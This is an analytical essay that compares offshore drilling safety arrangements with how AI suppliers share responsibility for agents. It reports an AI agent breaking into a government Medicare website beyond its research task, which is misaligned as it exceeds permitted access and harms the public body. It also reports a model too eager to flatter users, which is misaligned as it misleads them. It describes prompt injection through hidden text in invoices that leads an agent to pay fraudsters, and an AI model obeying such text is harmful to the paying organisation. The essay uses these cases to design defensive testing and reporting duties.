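A separate AI liability directive could have helped with some other claims. The Commission proposed it in 2022 to make fault easier to prove in ordinary lawsuits, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament debated in October 2026 whether to revive something like it. Socialist and Green members wanted AI companies to answer for harm as other manufacturers do. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a new law to cover testing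 and development too, while Kokalari argued against more regulation.

How much such a law helped the hospital would depend on whether it covered financial losses and whether it made suppliers disclose records. Strict liability for physical injury would not cover a stolen payment.

### American statutes and lawsuits

California's AB 316, passed in 2025, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that another company was at fault.

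Colorado tried to divide the duties in advance. Its AI law, as passed in 2024, required developers of high-risk systems to tell the businesses using them about known risks and limitations, and required those businesses to manage the risks. The legislature postponed the law before it took effect. Like the EU's high-risk rules, it focused on decisions about matters such as jobs and loans, so it would not have covered an ordinary invoice agent.

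Courts have begun to consider whether a supplier can be held directly responsible for work it does on a customer's behalf. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued the company whose screening software employers had used. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that in July 2024 a federal court in California let the applicant proceed with a claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. "Agent" here has its older legal meaning of somebody who acts for another. The court did not decide whether Workday had discriminated against anyone.

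As in the Black Elk ruling, the court had to decide whether a rule written for one company also covered another that did part of its work. US employment discrimination law expressly includes an employer's agents, which gave the applicant a basis for suing the supplier. The offshore welding rules gave prosecutors no similar basis for charging the contractors. Lawmakers who want to include orchestrators would do well to name them, instead of leaving a judge to decide what "you" means.

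In a newer case, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled people about the models' safety. The case may clarify what a model provider owes to strangers, but it is less likely to show how separate companies should share responsibility, because it focuses on one company's conduct.

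Blycha and colleagues say it is an open question whether a company should be strictly liable for an agent that directs other agents. They worry that companies will avoid using agents if they cannot manage or insure the risk. That concern has some force, but Blycha and colleagues also propose their own technical and legal system to solve the problem.

The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes another proposal, which would treat substandard training data as a manufacturing defect and so put more of the burden on whoever trained the model. It also reports that Deven Desai and Mark Riedl prefer technical controls on agents to new legal rules modelled on human agents. For the invoice agent, a technical limit on payments would act faster than a lawsuit, but the law may still be needed to make somebody install it.

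### Which offshore system this resembles

For high-risk systems, the AI Act most resembles SEMS, the American offshore rule, though it has some Norwegian features. One company, the system provider, has most of the duties, as the operator does under SEMS. Both laws rely on written agreements with other companies, but SEMS leaves it to the operator to obtain them, while Article 25 binds the supplier too. Article 25 also requires suppliers to inform the system provider, a duty with no counterpart in the SEMS guidance.

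The model provider's separate duties are closer to Norway's approach, because it answers for work that it controls itself. Also as in Norway, regulators do not accept a document in advance for most of the listed high-risk uses. The system's provider assesses it and keeps the evidence ready for inspection. Britain's practice of having an outsider challenge the argument before work starts has no close equivalent here.

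An ordinary invoice agent is regulated more like American offshore operators were before 2010, when safety management was voluntary. The Cloud Security Alliance and similar groups offer schemes for dividing the safety work, but companies don't have to follow them.

Norway's duty to see to it that others comply would require the builder to check that its suppliers' controls worked in its own product, rather than just collect their documents. Neither Article 25 nor SEMS fully provides for this. The builder might, for example, send test invoices containing hidden text through the complete agent after every change to the model or platform, and suspend payments if the agent obeyed the text. Such tests would reveal hazards that arise only when the parts work together, and make it harder for companies to defend relying on assumptions about each other's controls.

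The difficulty is bargaining power. BP hired Transocean and could set conditions, inspect the rig or choose another contractor. A small software firm cannot expect to inspect a leading AI company, and most agents depend on only three families of models. If the law made the firm answer for everything its suppliers did, the firm would have another duty without the control needed to meet it.

The duty would be more reasonable if it covered only what the firm could test or refuse to use. The orchestrator could have a similar duty for its platform. The model provider would need to keep its own duties, as contractors do in Norway. Otherwise the smallest company in the chain could end up supervising the largest, with no way to make it cooperate.

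## How bridging documents divide the work of safety

The law can make one company responsible for a rig and another for the well, but it rarely settles whose manual a driller should follow when oil and gas start to enter the hole. Companies settle that between themselves in a bridging document. The one BP and Transocean used left out well control, and auditors have since found serious weaknesses in others.

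### How two companies write one

An oil company and a rig owner can't use both of their safety management systems in full, because the two will conflict somewhere. They can't easily discard one either, because the crew has trained on the rig owner's manual, and the oil company's rules may contain precautions for the kind of well being drilled.

To write a bridging document, the operator and the drilling contractor begin with a gap analysis. People from both companies compare their procedures task by task and note where they agree, where they conflict and where either omits something. For example, the operator's manual might require the driller to check for flow before closing the well, while the contractor's manual requires closing it first and checking afterwards. Omissions are easier to overlook, such as when neither manual covers an unusual fluid like BP's spacer at Macondo.

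WorkSafe Western Australia's *Bridging documents and simultaneous operations (SIMOPS)* (2024) is a guide for jobs in which two operations run at once, such as drilling next to a working platform. It recommends that experienced workers from every company, including contractors and service providers, help look for hazards. They should look for possible major accidents that the companies did not identify when each planned its normal work, and check that the existing barriers still suit the combined job.

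The companies then decide whose procedure governs each task. WorkSafe's guide allows one procedure to take precedence for the whole job or only for a phase of it. If their safety policies differ, the companies can adopt one of them or write a new one. *HSE management guidelines for working together in a contract environment*, from the International Association of Oil & Gas Producers (IOGP), uses an early risk assessment to determine which company's management system should govern the work. In the North Sea, the contractor's manual usually takes precedence for well control, which seems sensible because the crew may have to act on it quickly.

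Each barrier also needs an owner. "The contractor" is too vague, because it could mean the driller, the driller's supervisor or a manager on shore. Crews change every few weeks, so it is usually more practical to name a post rather than a person in the agreement and keep a separate list of who holds it.

The companies also agree in advance who will take command in an emergency. WorkSafe recommends an emergency plan that names the person or position with ultimate control, shows the chain of command, lists contact details for every company and schedules drills. Under the guide, the company in charge of the host facility always keeps ultimate control of the joint job.

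Representatives of each company then approve the document. In Western Australia they can submit it to the regulator for acceptance, and it becomes an annex to the host facility's safety case.

A bridging document still needs testing after it is signed. Many companies "drill the well on paper", meaning that the crew, the operator's representative and the main contractors meet on shore to talk through the plan. North Sea regulators recommend using these meetings to try out the bridging document on realistic emergencies, correct whatever causes confusion, and train people on the corrected version. The companies also have to revise the document as the work changes. BSEE, the US offshore regulator, advises companies to update their bridging documents when their safety programmes change (*Common Operator Deficiencies Discovered by Safety Environmental Management System (SEMS) Audits*, 2020).

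### One task, filled in

The pressure test that went wrong at Macondo shows how much a single entry in a bridging document has to cover. The example below is invented, and a real document would probably set it out as one row of a wide table.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Negative pressure test of the cement, before the crew removes mud from the riser |
| Hazard | Oil and gas entering the well through faulty cement |
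| Governing procedure | The contractor's well control manual, with figures from the operator's well plan |
| Difference found | The operator's manual lets the crew watch one pipe, but the contractor's requires two. The crew will watch two. |
| Supplies the expected readings and limits | Operator's drilling engineer, in writing, before the test |
| Runs the test | Contractor's toolpusher, who supervises the drill crew |
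| Accepts the result | Operator's well site leader, but only if every reading is within the limits |
| If a reading is outside the limits | The test has failed, and work stops until the operator's wells manager on shore approves a new plan |
| If the well flows unexpectedly | The driller closes the well without asking anyone |
| Commands in an emergency | Contractor's offshore installation manager |
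| Check | Both companies rehearse a failed test before drilling, and the operator's engineer reviews the record of each real one |
| Revise | When the well plan, the fluids or either manual changes |

The entry contains no pressure figures, so the companies can use it on one well after another.

Writing entries like this for every task would take a very long time, and few people would read the result. It makes more sense to write them for the barriers against major accidents and briefly cover life vests and travel.

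### What the industry's templates add

IOGP's *Guide to preparing HSE plans and Bridging documents* (Report 423-02) supplements the association's broader guidelines on contracting. According to the guide's introduction, reproduced in Kurniawan (2017), the health, safety and environment (HSE) plan should form part of the contract when the client awards the work. The plan sets out which steps the client and contractor will take, who will take them and by when. It assigns the upkeep of every control to "specific, named persons" for the life of the contract.

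The broader guidelines divide contracting into eight phases, from planning to final evaluation. IOGP says they also apply between a contractor and its subcontractors. The main advantage of starting at the planning phase is that, before the award, a client can still choose another contractor or pay for extra precautions, which are both much harder to do once the rig has arrived.

IOGP's templates are general, whereas the American Petroleum Institute's *Well Construction Interface Document Guidelines* (Bulletin 97) covers the well itself. The current edition, published in December 2013, is meant to work alongside the ordinary health and safety bridging document. One part links the operator's safety management system to the contractor's safe work practices. It outlines responsibilities, explains how to communicate the authority to stop work, and gives the contractor a way to take part when a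 change in the work might call for a new risk assessment. The other part covers the well plan, including the design, the barriers and the risks to them, and how the companies will carry out the work. It can also include rig-specific instructions, such as how to close the well and how the blowout preventer is set up.

The bulletin came out of the response to Macondo. *Industry preparing bridging document to facilitate safety case preparation for deepwater GOM* (Hsieh, 2010) reports that a group of operators and drilling contractors began drafting the bulletin in July 2010, when the industry expected the United States to require safety cases. The group wanted the rig contractor to understand what the critical barriers were, how they were installed and tested, how they could fail and how to prevent those failures. At Macondo, if BP and Transocean had asked how the pressure test itself could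 fail, somebody might have thought of a blocked kill line. The group also expected the contractor to use its authority to stop work if the operator changed the well plan "on the fly".

Bulletin 97 covers only the operator and the drilling contractor. The Center for Offshore Safety's guidance offers sample interface agreements for any operator or contractor that has a safety management system and relies on another company for work, equipment, supplies or information. A drilling contractor could therefore use it with its own suppliers. At Macondo, this kind of agreement could have covered the M-I SWACO specialist who wrote the pumping procedure. The center is an industry body set up after the blowout and run by the API. According to *Safety first, safety always* (Winter, 2022), the center combines parts of different companies' programmes into guidance that a large or small operator can adapt.

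All of these templates are voluntary. The SEMS rule (eCFR, *30 CFR Part 250 Subpart S*, 2024) does require a documented agreement with each contractor, who may adopt suitable parts of the operator's programme. The rule makes three of the Center for Offshore Safety's other documents binding, but not its guidance on interface agreements. Western Australian law doesn't mention bridging documents. It requires a safety case that covers everything happening at a facility, and companies that work together need some way to connect their safety cases.

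### What auditors found in the North Sea

The best evidence on how bridging documents work in practice comes from *Human and Organisational Factors in Well Control*, by the North Sea Offshore Authorities Forum (NSOAF), a group of the region's safety regulators. In 2012 and 2013, regulators from Britain, Norway, Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands audited operators, drilling contractors and service companies, completing 11 audits in all. They used a common set of questions, read the companies' documents, and interviewed staff onshore and offshore.

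All the companies had bridging documents, but the quality varied. Many had done no proper gap analysis. In one case, both companies' well control manuals were in use. In another, people could not easily access key procedures the document referred to. A third audit found no bridging document for well control, and nobody had checked whether the two companies' procedures matched. Two years earlier, Offshore Norge (2011), Norway's industry association, had recommended that operators and drilling contractors have a document setting out the chain of command and procedures for well control.

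The most worrying example concerned who could close the well. On every rig, the auditors heard firm assurances that the driller had this authority, and one cabin had a poster saying that drillers needed no permission. But on one rig, the bridging document made closing the well a joint decision between the contractor's rig manager and the client. In an emergency, the driller might still have acted alone, but a driller who had read the document might have lost valuable minutes looking for two managers.

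The regulators also found that the people who received and used these documents often had not examined them closely enough. Some companies left other contractors out of the arrangements. One client preferred to discuss the well plan with each contractor separately, which avoids a large meeting but makes it harder to notice when two of them make different assumptions.

Checks after signing were weak too. One bridging document required the client to audit its contractors' safety management systems periodically, but staff on shore said only one audit had taken place since April 2011. On at least two rigs, the regulators saw no evidence that anyone had audited the drilling contractor's system. They also noted that contractors weren't auditing their clients' systems before adopting parts of them. That audit is easy to forget because the client is paying, but the contractor's crew will have to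 work by the client's manual.

The 11 audits did not show that these weaknesses had caused accidents, and the sample is small, although the regulators considered it reasonably representative. The regulators also found much to praise, including clear controls, knowledgeable crews and some bridging documents with well-defined roles. They still called the quality of these arrangements "a potentially major weakness". They thought roles should be specific enough for people to follow in an emergency "without further clarification". The document on the shared decision to close the well would not meet that standard.

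### Have the documents improved?

Later audits suggest that the problem persists, though none of them studied bridging documents in the same detail.

In the United States, BSEE (2024) analysed 50 reports from audits carried out between 2020 and 2023. It found many cases in which operators had no process for reviewing and updating their bridging agreements, or for making sure that people followed them. The previous round of audits had found the same problem. Sixty percent of the reports listed at least one deficiency in safe work practices. That category includes contractor management but also covers matters such as work permits and chemical labels, so the figure does not show how many operators had a problem with their agreements.

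The real number could be higher than the audits suggest, because auditors seldom visit drilling rigs, where the operator's and contractor's procedures have to work together. Of the 48 rigs active in US waters in early 2023, 24 had never had a SEMS audit. Operators may argue that a newly hired rig has too few records to examine, or that a rig near the end of its contract isn't worth examining. On a short contract, these two arguments leave very little time for an audit.

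*Maintaining Safe Operations* (Döerband, Boulakhrif and colleagues, 2023) describes another audit of drilling rigs by the North Sea regulators. The audit was mainly about maintenance, risk assessment and leadership, but it also found several failures between companies. One involved a permit for cold venting, in which a crew releases gas without burning it. The permit and its accompanying papers omitted necessary precautions such as stopping any work that could ignite the gas, keeping helicopters away, warning nearby vessels and waiting for a suitable wind. The permit referred to another company's risk assessments, but those were for testing a well and did not specifically cover venting. It also did not mention the rig's own venting procedures.

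One company had supplied a risk assessment and the other had issued a permit, but the assessment was about a different task. A gap analysis would have caught this only if someone had read the assessment, rather than just checking that both documents existed.

### Why a contractor's lawyers might object

More detailed agreements would address much of this criticism, but they can increase a company's legal risk. IADC's *Bridging Documents*, a presentation from the drilling contractors' association, warns of extra contractual risk and "an expanded standard of care". The standard of care is the level of caution the law expects of a company.

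Suppose a contractor's manual requires a weekly check of some equipment, as is usual in the industry, and the operator's manual requires a daily one. If the bridging document adopts the operator's whole manual, the contractor has promised daily checks, perhaps without noticing. Missing one is a breach of contract. After an accident, an injured worker's lawyer could also use the missed check as evidence of carelessness, even if weekly checks would have been reasonable. A company that takes on a safety task for somebody else can also, in some circumstances, owe a duty to the people who rely on it.

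The presentation also links failures of process to claims of gross negligence, meaning extreme carelessness, citing arguments from the Macondo litigation as an example. The worry may be especially strong in the United States because, after the Black Elk ruling, many offshore safety rules do not directly bind contractors. A bridging document may therefore give a contractor a duty it would not otherwise have.

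The IADC recommends setting out a clear hierarchy and responsibilities, defining terms, keeping the document simple and focused, and taking care over standards of performance. It also advises drafters to "avoid incorporation", meaning they should not make a whole outside document part of the agreement. A contractor should also keep control of its own work. For example, a drafter might replace a promise to follow "all of the operator's safety standards" with a reference to one numbered procedure for one task, and state which document prevails if two conflict.

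Most of this would improve safety too. A driller can follow one numbered procedure more easily than two complete manuals, and nobody can act on a promise to meet the "highest standards". North Sea regulators and cautious lawyers would probably both object to the entry that left two managers to decide whether to close the well.

Their interests conflict over duties to report hazards. A lawyer might well remove a clause requiring the contractor to tell the operator about any hazard it notices, because after an accident somebody can nearly always find a warning that the contractor didn't pass on. But such a clause might have brought Transocean's worries about gas in the riser to BP's attention. A reasonable compromise would be a narrower duty, such as sending the operator the contractor's annual review of well control events. The contractor could easily do this and prove it had, but the review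 would not cover a concern that nobody had written down.

### The nearest AI counterparts

The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0*, which the industry coalition CoSAI approved in May 2026, is the closest thing in AI to an offshore template. It divides an AI system into five layers: business use, information, application, platform and model. Tables show which kind of company is accountable for each part of these layers, which is responsible for doing the work and which gives support. The guiding principle is that every activity should have exactly one accountable party.

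CoSAI illustrates this with a chatbot that reveals personal data after a prompt injection attack. The model provider is accountable for how easily the attack fools the model, and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider has to limit how far the damage can spread. The application builder should have checked the input and restricted the chatbot's access to data, and the deployer should have decided which data it could reach. Each company therefore has something specific to fix and less to gain from arguing over who was to blame for the whole incident.

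The division is less clear when somebody needs to hold the invoice agent's payments to unfamiliar accounts. The framework gives agent platforms, or orchestrators, the "primary responsibility" for safety controls on the use of tools, and application builders a supporting one. But a later table makes the builder accountable for "application safety systems", with the orchestrator in support. A hold on payments could fit either description, so both companies could read the framework carefully and conclude that the other should build it.

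Accountability also changes with the agent's independence, which the framework rates from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, where a person approves each plan before the agent acts, the builder is mainly accountable for the agent's behaviour. At level 4, where people step in only for exceptions, the builder and the orchestrator share accountability. Sharing it is hard to reconcile with having exactly one accountable party. A hospital could also turn off approvals for routine invoices and so make the orchestrator partly accountable without its knowledge. CoSAI recommends that organisations record the level of their more independent agents and review it every quarter, but a fraudster could do a lot of damage in the three months between reviews.

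Model documentation and usage policies do part of the job of a bridging document. A model provider's documentation, often called a model card, describes how the provider developed and tested a model and what it is for. CoSAI also expects providers to publish the model's vulnerabilities and keep that information current. A usage policy sets out what customers may and may not do with the model. Both are useful, but one company writes them and the others receive them. The offshore equivalent would be a contractor handing over its manual and the operator handing over a list of forbidden activities, with nobody comparing the two.

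The missing steps are mostly the ones that require particular companies to sit down together:

- *Comparing procedures.* A general framework cannot show that one builder removes hidden text from emails but not from invoices, or that its model provider assumes it removes both.
- *Choosing which procedure governs.* If the orchestrator's software retries a failed payment and the builder's instructions forbid retries, someone has to decide which rule wins.
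- *Naming posts.* CoSAI assigns work to types of company. Its example of a scheme for halting agents does mention an "incident commander", who must act within seconds, but not which company employs that person.
- *Agreeing and rehearsing.* Publishing a framework or a model card commits nobody else to it. The companies would still have to sign an agreement and try it out together, for instance by sending a fraudulent invoice through the whole system and seeing who responds.

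Companies that want to do this work could use CoSAI's implementation playbook and its lists of evidence to request from suppliers. CoSAI also recommends contract clauses for the most independent agents that state who is accountable for the outcome.

A leading model provider is unlikely to negotiate a separate document with every small software firm. The offshore industry offers a partial answer. A rig's general procedures stay much the same from one customer to the next, and the companies add what is specific to each well. A model provider could publish one standard set of commitments, such as how it tests for hidden instructions and whom to call in an emergency. The builder and orchestrator would then negotiate only the entries for their own product. The builder would have little say over the provider's part, but it could see which hazards that part left out.

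## Passing on changes and incidents between companies

A bridging document covers the work as the companies expect to do it. But well plans change during drilling, and an AI service can change overnight. Companies also learn from accidents and near misses after signing the document. The people who control the affected barrier need to know about these changes and lessons, but at Macondo some of this information never reached them.

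### How a company manages a change

"Management of change" is the rule that a company assesses a change for new hazards, and tells the people affected, before making it. CSB describes BP's rules and the voluntary American standard of the time, which together amount to these steps:

1. Someone proposes the change in writing, with the technical reasons for it. BP also asked for a justification, such as better safety or lower cost.
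2. Reviewers look for new hazards and for effects on other people's work. At BP, these were usually managers accountable for the overall result.
3. Somebody with the authority to do so approves or refuses the change. A change in well design also needed BP's top engineer for that part of the business.
4. The company rewrites the affected procedures and retrains people.
5. It tells everyone whose work is affected, and only then makes the change.

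The one exemption from review is a "replacement in kind", which swaps something for an equivalent with the same specifications, such as a worn valve for a new one of the same model. Without this exemption, companies would have to do paperwork for every routine replacement. But somebody has to judge whether the replacement is equivalent, and if they wrongly decide that it is, a change that needed review won't get any.

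The process is harder when one company's change affects another's hazards. An operator that revises the well plan can endanger the contractor's rig and crew, and a contractor that replaces equipment or people can undermine the operator's plan. The company making the change knows what is new, but the other company may know more about what could go wrong. BP expected its contractors to use their own change systems and to include BP "as appropriate", which required them to know when a change mattered to BP. No American guidance at the time explained how a drilling contractor should challenge a client's well design.

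### The changes nobody assessed at Macondo

CSB lists three changes that BP and Transocean made to the plan for plugging the well without first assessing the hazards. One was to use the leftover spacer that probably clogged the kill line. The other two concerned the cement.

The plan called for foamed cement, which contains gas. BP had warned staff in its guidance that foamed cement could turn out very different in the well from its design, and had told them to assess the risk case by case. The cement was also left over from an earlier well, where the plan had not involved foam, and it contained an additive that prevents foam. Neither the crew nor management evaluated its conversion to foamed cement.

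Both leftover materials were accepted as replacements in kind. That is hard to defend, because one was a cement with an anti-foaming additive and the other was a spacer made from material designed to plug cracks.

BP did review one change that involved the cement job, and senior managers approved it in a document dated 14 April, six days before the blowout. They considered the risk that cementing would fracture the rock, but the document left out the difficulties of foamed cement and any instruction for the crew to watch for a failed seal. The crew was about to rely on that cement as its main barrier while removing the mud. A completed form therefore shows only that somebody assessed the hazards they thought of.

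BP's wells team leader did not start a review for other changes, including those to the pressure test. The leader thought the changes were minor and the team was experienced.

Transocean's policy required a formal review of changes to people, rig procedures, safety equipment and software, among other things, but the company carried out none while drilling Macondo. After the accident, it criticised BP for the missing reviews and said BP should have analysed the hazards of the pressure test and written the procedure. According to the CSB, each company had presumed the other was responsible for a proper procedure, leaving the crew to improvise.

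CSB also compared the two companies' written rules with ten elements of good practice:

| Element | BP's rules | Transocean's rules | US offshore rules in 2010 | US offshore rules after Macondo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight basic elements, including review, approval, training and communication | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tracking changes and auditing the process | No | No | No | Yes |
| Reducing risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Implied | Yes | No | No |

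The companies' written rules went well beyond the law. But both sets of rules lacked the one element that could have revealed that people were not following the other nine. The new American rules include it, but only for operators.

BP said afterwards that better management of change could have raised awareness of how difficult the cement job was, which seems a fair estimate of the benefit. Someone reviewing the leftover cement could have asked whether it contained anything that would stop it foaming, and ordered a test. But the additive may not have harmed the cement, and foamed cement was risky anyway.

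### Warnings that did not arrive

Transocean had had similar trouble on its rigs before. In February 2009, gas and mud reached the deck of the M.G. Hulme, Jr., a rig drilling for the Italian company Eni off West Africa. The crew did not notice the kick until the gas had passed the blowout preventer. Transocean's investigators found that the crew had received too little detail about the well, and that Transocean had not challenged Eni about this.

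A closer parallel came on 23 December 2009, when the Sedco 711 was working for Shell in the North Sea. After successfully testing a barrier in the well, the crew was replacing heavy fluid with lighter fluid when the barrier failed. Gas and mud reached the rig but didn't ignite, and the crew closed the blowout preventer in time. An employee monitoring the well had reported extra fluid, but the driller attributed it to something else, and the employee did not report again when the flow kept rising. Shell's investigators found that people had trusted the test so firmly that they looked for explanations on the rig instead of in the well.

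Transocean then had to pass the lesson from the North Sea to the Gulf of Mexico. At the end of March 2010, a Transocean manager in the Gulf wrote to colleagues that they were "still on the fence" about sending an advisory. Colleagues in the North Sea replied that Shell expected a change to the well control manual and would ask what its other rigs were doing. Transocean then prepared an advisory for the Gulf, dated 5 April, which included the warning "Do not be complacent because the reservoir has been isolated and inflow tested."

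The Deepwater Horizon's crew never received the advisory. The manager who should have forwarded the email was on holiday, and neither the manager nor the stand-in passed it on. Transocean also posted the advisory on an internal system, but the system alerted only employees who had subscribed to new documents.

The Gulf version was also much weaker than the North Sea version. It described a "well control event" and some new text for the manual. The North Sea version mentioned 11 lost days, a cost of about €5.2 million, misplaced faith in a tested barrier and other work that had made it harder to monitor the fluid. Even if the Gulf advisory had arrived, the crew might have seen it as one more reminder to be careful. They would have been more likely to take the North Sea version seriously, because it described mistakes a crew could recognise in its own work.

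Most of this was a failure within Transocean. Still, the emails suggest that a large customer can prompt a contractor to pass on a warning by asking about it. BP had no such reason to ask, since the Sedco 711 was working for Shell.

BP knew about the kick at Macondo on 8 March 2010. The well flowed for about 30 minutes before the crew noticed, and 35 barrels of fluid entered it. In 2009, Transocean's crews caught 84% of kicks before they reached 20 barrels.

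BP's rules required a report in its incident system, but nobody filed one. The wells team leader did not know that such a kick had to be reported. BP's specialists shared their technical lessons by email. In its own report, Transocean blamed unexpectedly high pressure in the rock and listed no corrective actions. The rig manager emailed BP's team leader Transocean's finding that the crew needed to recognise hazards better. After the blowout, the team leader called the crew's response to the kick "very poor". Both managers apparently knew the most important lesson, but neither company recorded it where somebody would have had to act on it.

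Current US rules would only partly help. An operator has to send an investigation's conclusions to appropriate people "within their organization", which excludes the drilling contractor and other operators that hire the same rigs. Lawyers can further delay the sharing of information. A consultant from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, told a government forum that companies start withholding information after an accident because they fear punishment. CSB also warns against sending people too much information. It recommends separating warnings that need immediate action from those that can wait, and making a named person responsible for following up.

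### What can change in an AI service

In the chain behind the hospitals' invoice agent, every company can make a change that alters somebody else's hazard.

| Change | Who might make it | What it could do to the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Model provider | Make it more likely to obey text hidden in an invoice |
| Retirement of an old version | Model provider | Force the builder onto a version it has not tested |
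| Altered hidden instructions | Orchestrator or builder | Tell the agent to finish tasks without asking, which undermines a rule about checking new accounts |
| New tool or wider permission | Orchestrator or builder | Let an agent that could only pay suppliers edit their bank details too |
| Switch to a different model | Orchestrator | Replace a model the builder tested with a cheaper one |
| New way of working | Hospital | Remove the human approval that the builder was counting on |

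"Hidden instructions" here means the text a company sends to the model before the customer's request, often called a system prompt. Customers normally can't see it. A company can edit it in minutes, so it is probably the easiest thing to change without a review.

Schnurr points out that some inputs stay fairly stable, while others, such as the documents an agent consults, change constantly. Nobody could carry out a formal review for every document change. The builder would do better to limit what any document can make the agent do, and keep formal reviews for changes to the model, instructions, tools and permissions.

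A change can pass a company's checks and still be a mistake, as OpenAI found in April 2025. On 24 and 25 April, it moved ChatGPT's users to a new version of its GPT-4o model that was far too eager to agree with them. In May, OpenAI explained that its standard tests and a trial with some users had gone well. A few expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the difference to be subtle. After users complained, it edited the model's hidden instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

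BP's review of the cement job had the same weakness, because people checked for the problems they expected. OpenAI could at least restore the old version in about a day. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. The explanations would help builders more than the announcements, because a builder that knows only that something has changed must guess what to test.

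A business that uses a model through a provider's API can usually avoid surprise updates by choosing a fixed, dated version. In its 2025 documentation, OpenAI advised customers to do this for live products and to run their own tests before moving to another version. Anthropic stated in its own documentation that dated versions did not change, and promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Sixty days is enough for a firm that has its tests ready, but could be very short for one that must first work out what to test.

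Fixing the version also has limits. A builder that never updates keeps the old version's weaknesses and could miss, for example, an improvement in resistance to hidden text. If the orchestrator chooses the model, the builder needs a promise from the orchestrator. Schnurr notes that many businesses get their model through a cloud company. A notice from the model provider helps these businesses only if the cloud company passes it on.

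### The Medicare breach and its 83 days

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The internal agent was researching medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that it first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another health agency. It then got into the Medicare site and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information.

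The government's emails, released in November, make it possible to divide up the delay. The dates are in Australian time.

| Period | Length | What held up the news |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI had not yet documented the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI knew but had not told Australia |
| 10 to 11 September | Almost 36 hours | OpenAI's email sat in an inbox for tip-offs from the public |
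| 11 September to about 19 September | About 8 days | The agency was checking the report, and the prime minister's office had not heard |

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation for the second period: it wanted to finish investigating and then provide a detailed account. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

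A two-line warning in mid-August would have been more useful than waiting until September to send five careful paragraphs, because the agency could have begun closing the hole as soon as it knew which website was affected.

A reporting deadline would have shortened only the second period. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing past training and evaluation runs, so the longest delay came from not reviewing them sooner. The last two periods were on the government's side, where staff checked the inbox once a day and, according to Bot Mutiny, did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. The missed advisory at Transocean also began with an email that nobody was ready to act on.

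The Australian government plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). AI companies have no such duty yet. The government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, but the one on reporting is only that officials consider a time limit, and it has no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

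OpenAI had trained the model and was running the agent, and the victim had no relationship with the company, so the breach was not a failure between suppliers. In one respect this makes the case more worrying for supply chains, because even a single company that held all the records took months to find the problem and report it.

### Who has to tell whom

Most existing and planned reporting duties require companies to report to governments. Once the EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply, providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to national authorities. Article 73, as passed in 2024, generally gives them up to 15 days after learning of an incident, and less time for deaths and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers of the most capable models report to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models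 to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, also within 15 days. The law's definition of these incidents focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it would probably not have covered the Medicare breach.

Between companies, the duties are much thinner. For the ordinary invoice agent in the EU, they look roughly like this:

| Who knows | Who needs to know | Duty under the AI Act |
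|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Builder | Keep the model's documentation up to date, but no deadline for warning of an incident |
| Orchestrator | Builder | None specific to incidents |
| Builder | Model provider or orchestrator | None |
| Hospital | Builder | None, unless the system is high-risk |
| One builder | Other builders using the same model | None |

For a high-risk system, the written agreement under Article 25 could fill some of these gaps, and a hospital would have to inform the system's provider of a serious incident. For the invoice agent, whether companies must tell each other about changes and incidents depends entirely on their contracts.

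The last row may be the most serious. Suppose a fraudster's hidden text fools one company's invoice agent. Every other agent built on the same model could immediately be vulnerable, but the first company has no duty to tell anyone and may prefer its customers not to find out. The model provider is best placed to collect reports of such incidents and warn everyone else, but it relies on builders to send them.

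Lawmakers have already written a direct duty of this kind for personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that handles personal data for another must tell it about a breach "without undue delay". The customer then normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator. A similar rule for AI suppliers would be fairly easy to write for incidents that cause harm. Near misses, such as the kick of 8 March, which hurt nobody, are harder to define, but they often provide the useful lessons.

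### What a small builder could do with a notice

Some suppliers will object that a warning about an unrepaired weakness also informs attackers. That is a good reason to leave out the details of an attack, but not to withhold the warning. For example, a model provider could tell builders to hold first payments to new accounts for a week without revealing which hidden text works. A builder that receives three notices a day will stop reading them, so providers could follow CSB's advice and keep a separate channel for the few that require action the same day.

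A builder can prepare for notices without having any power over its supplier. It needs an address that somebody checks every day, including when the usual person is on holiday. It also needs to decide in advance how it will respond to each type of notice. For example, it might lower the agent's payment limit within the hour if it is told of a new weakness, or book two weeks of testing if the provider is retiring a version.

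Before accepting a change, the builder would again test it on invoices with hidden text, and would need hundreds of them. If a new version obeys the hidden text once in 100 attempts on average, and the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* tests will reveal the problem is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 18% with 20 tests, 63% with 100 and 95% with 300. A small firm could run 300, since the tests can be automated. But a fraudster who can send thousands of invoices will find weaknesses too rare for 300 tests to catch reliably, so the payment limit still matters if the new version passes them all.

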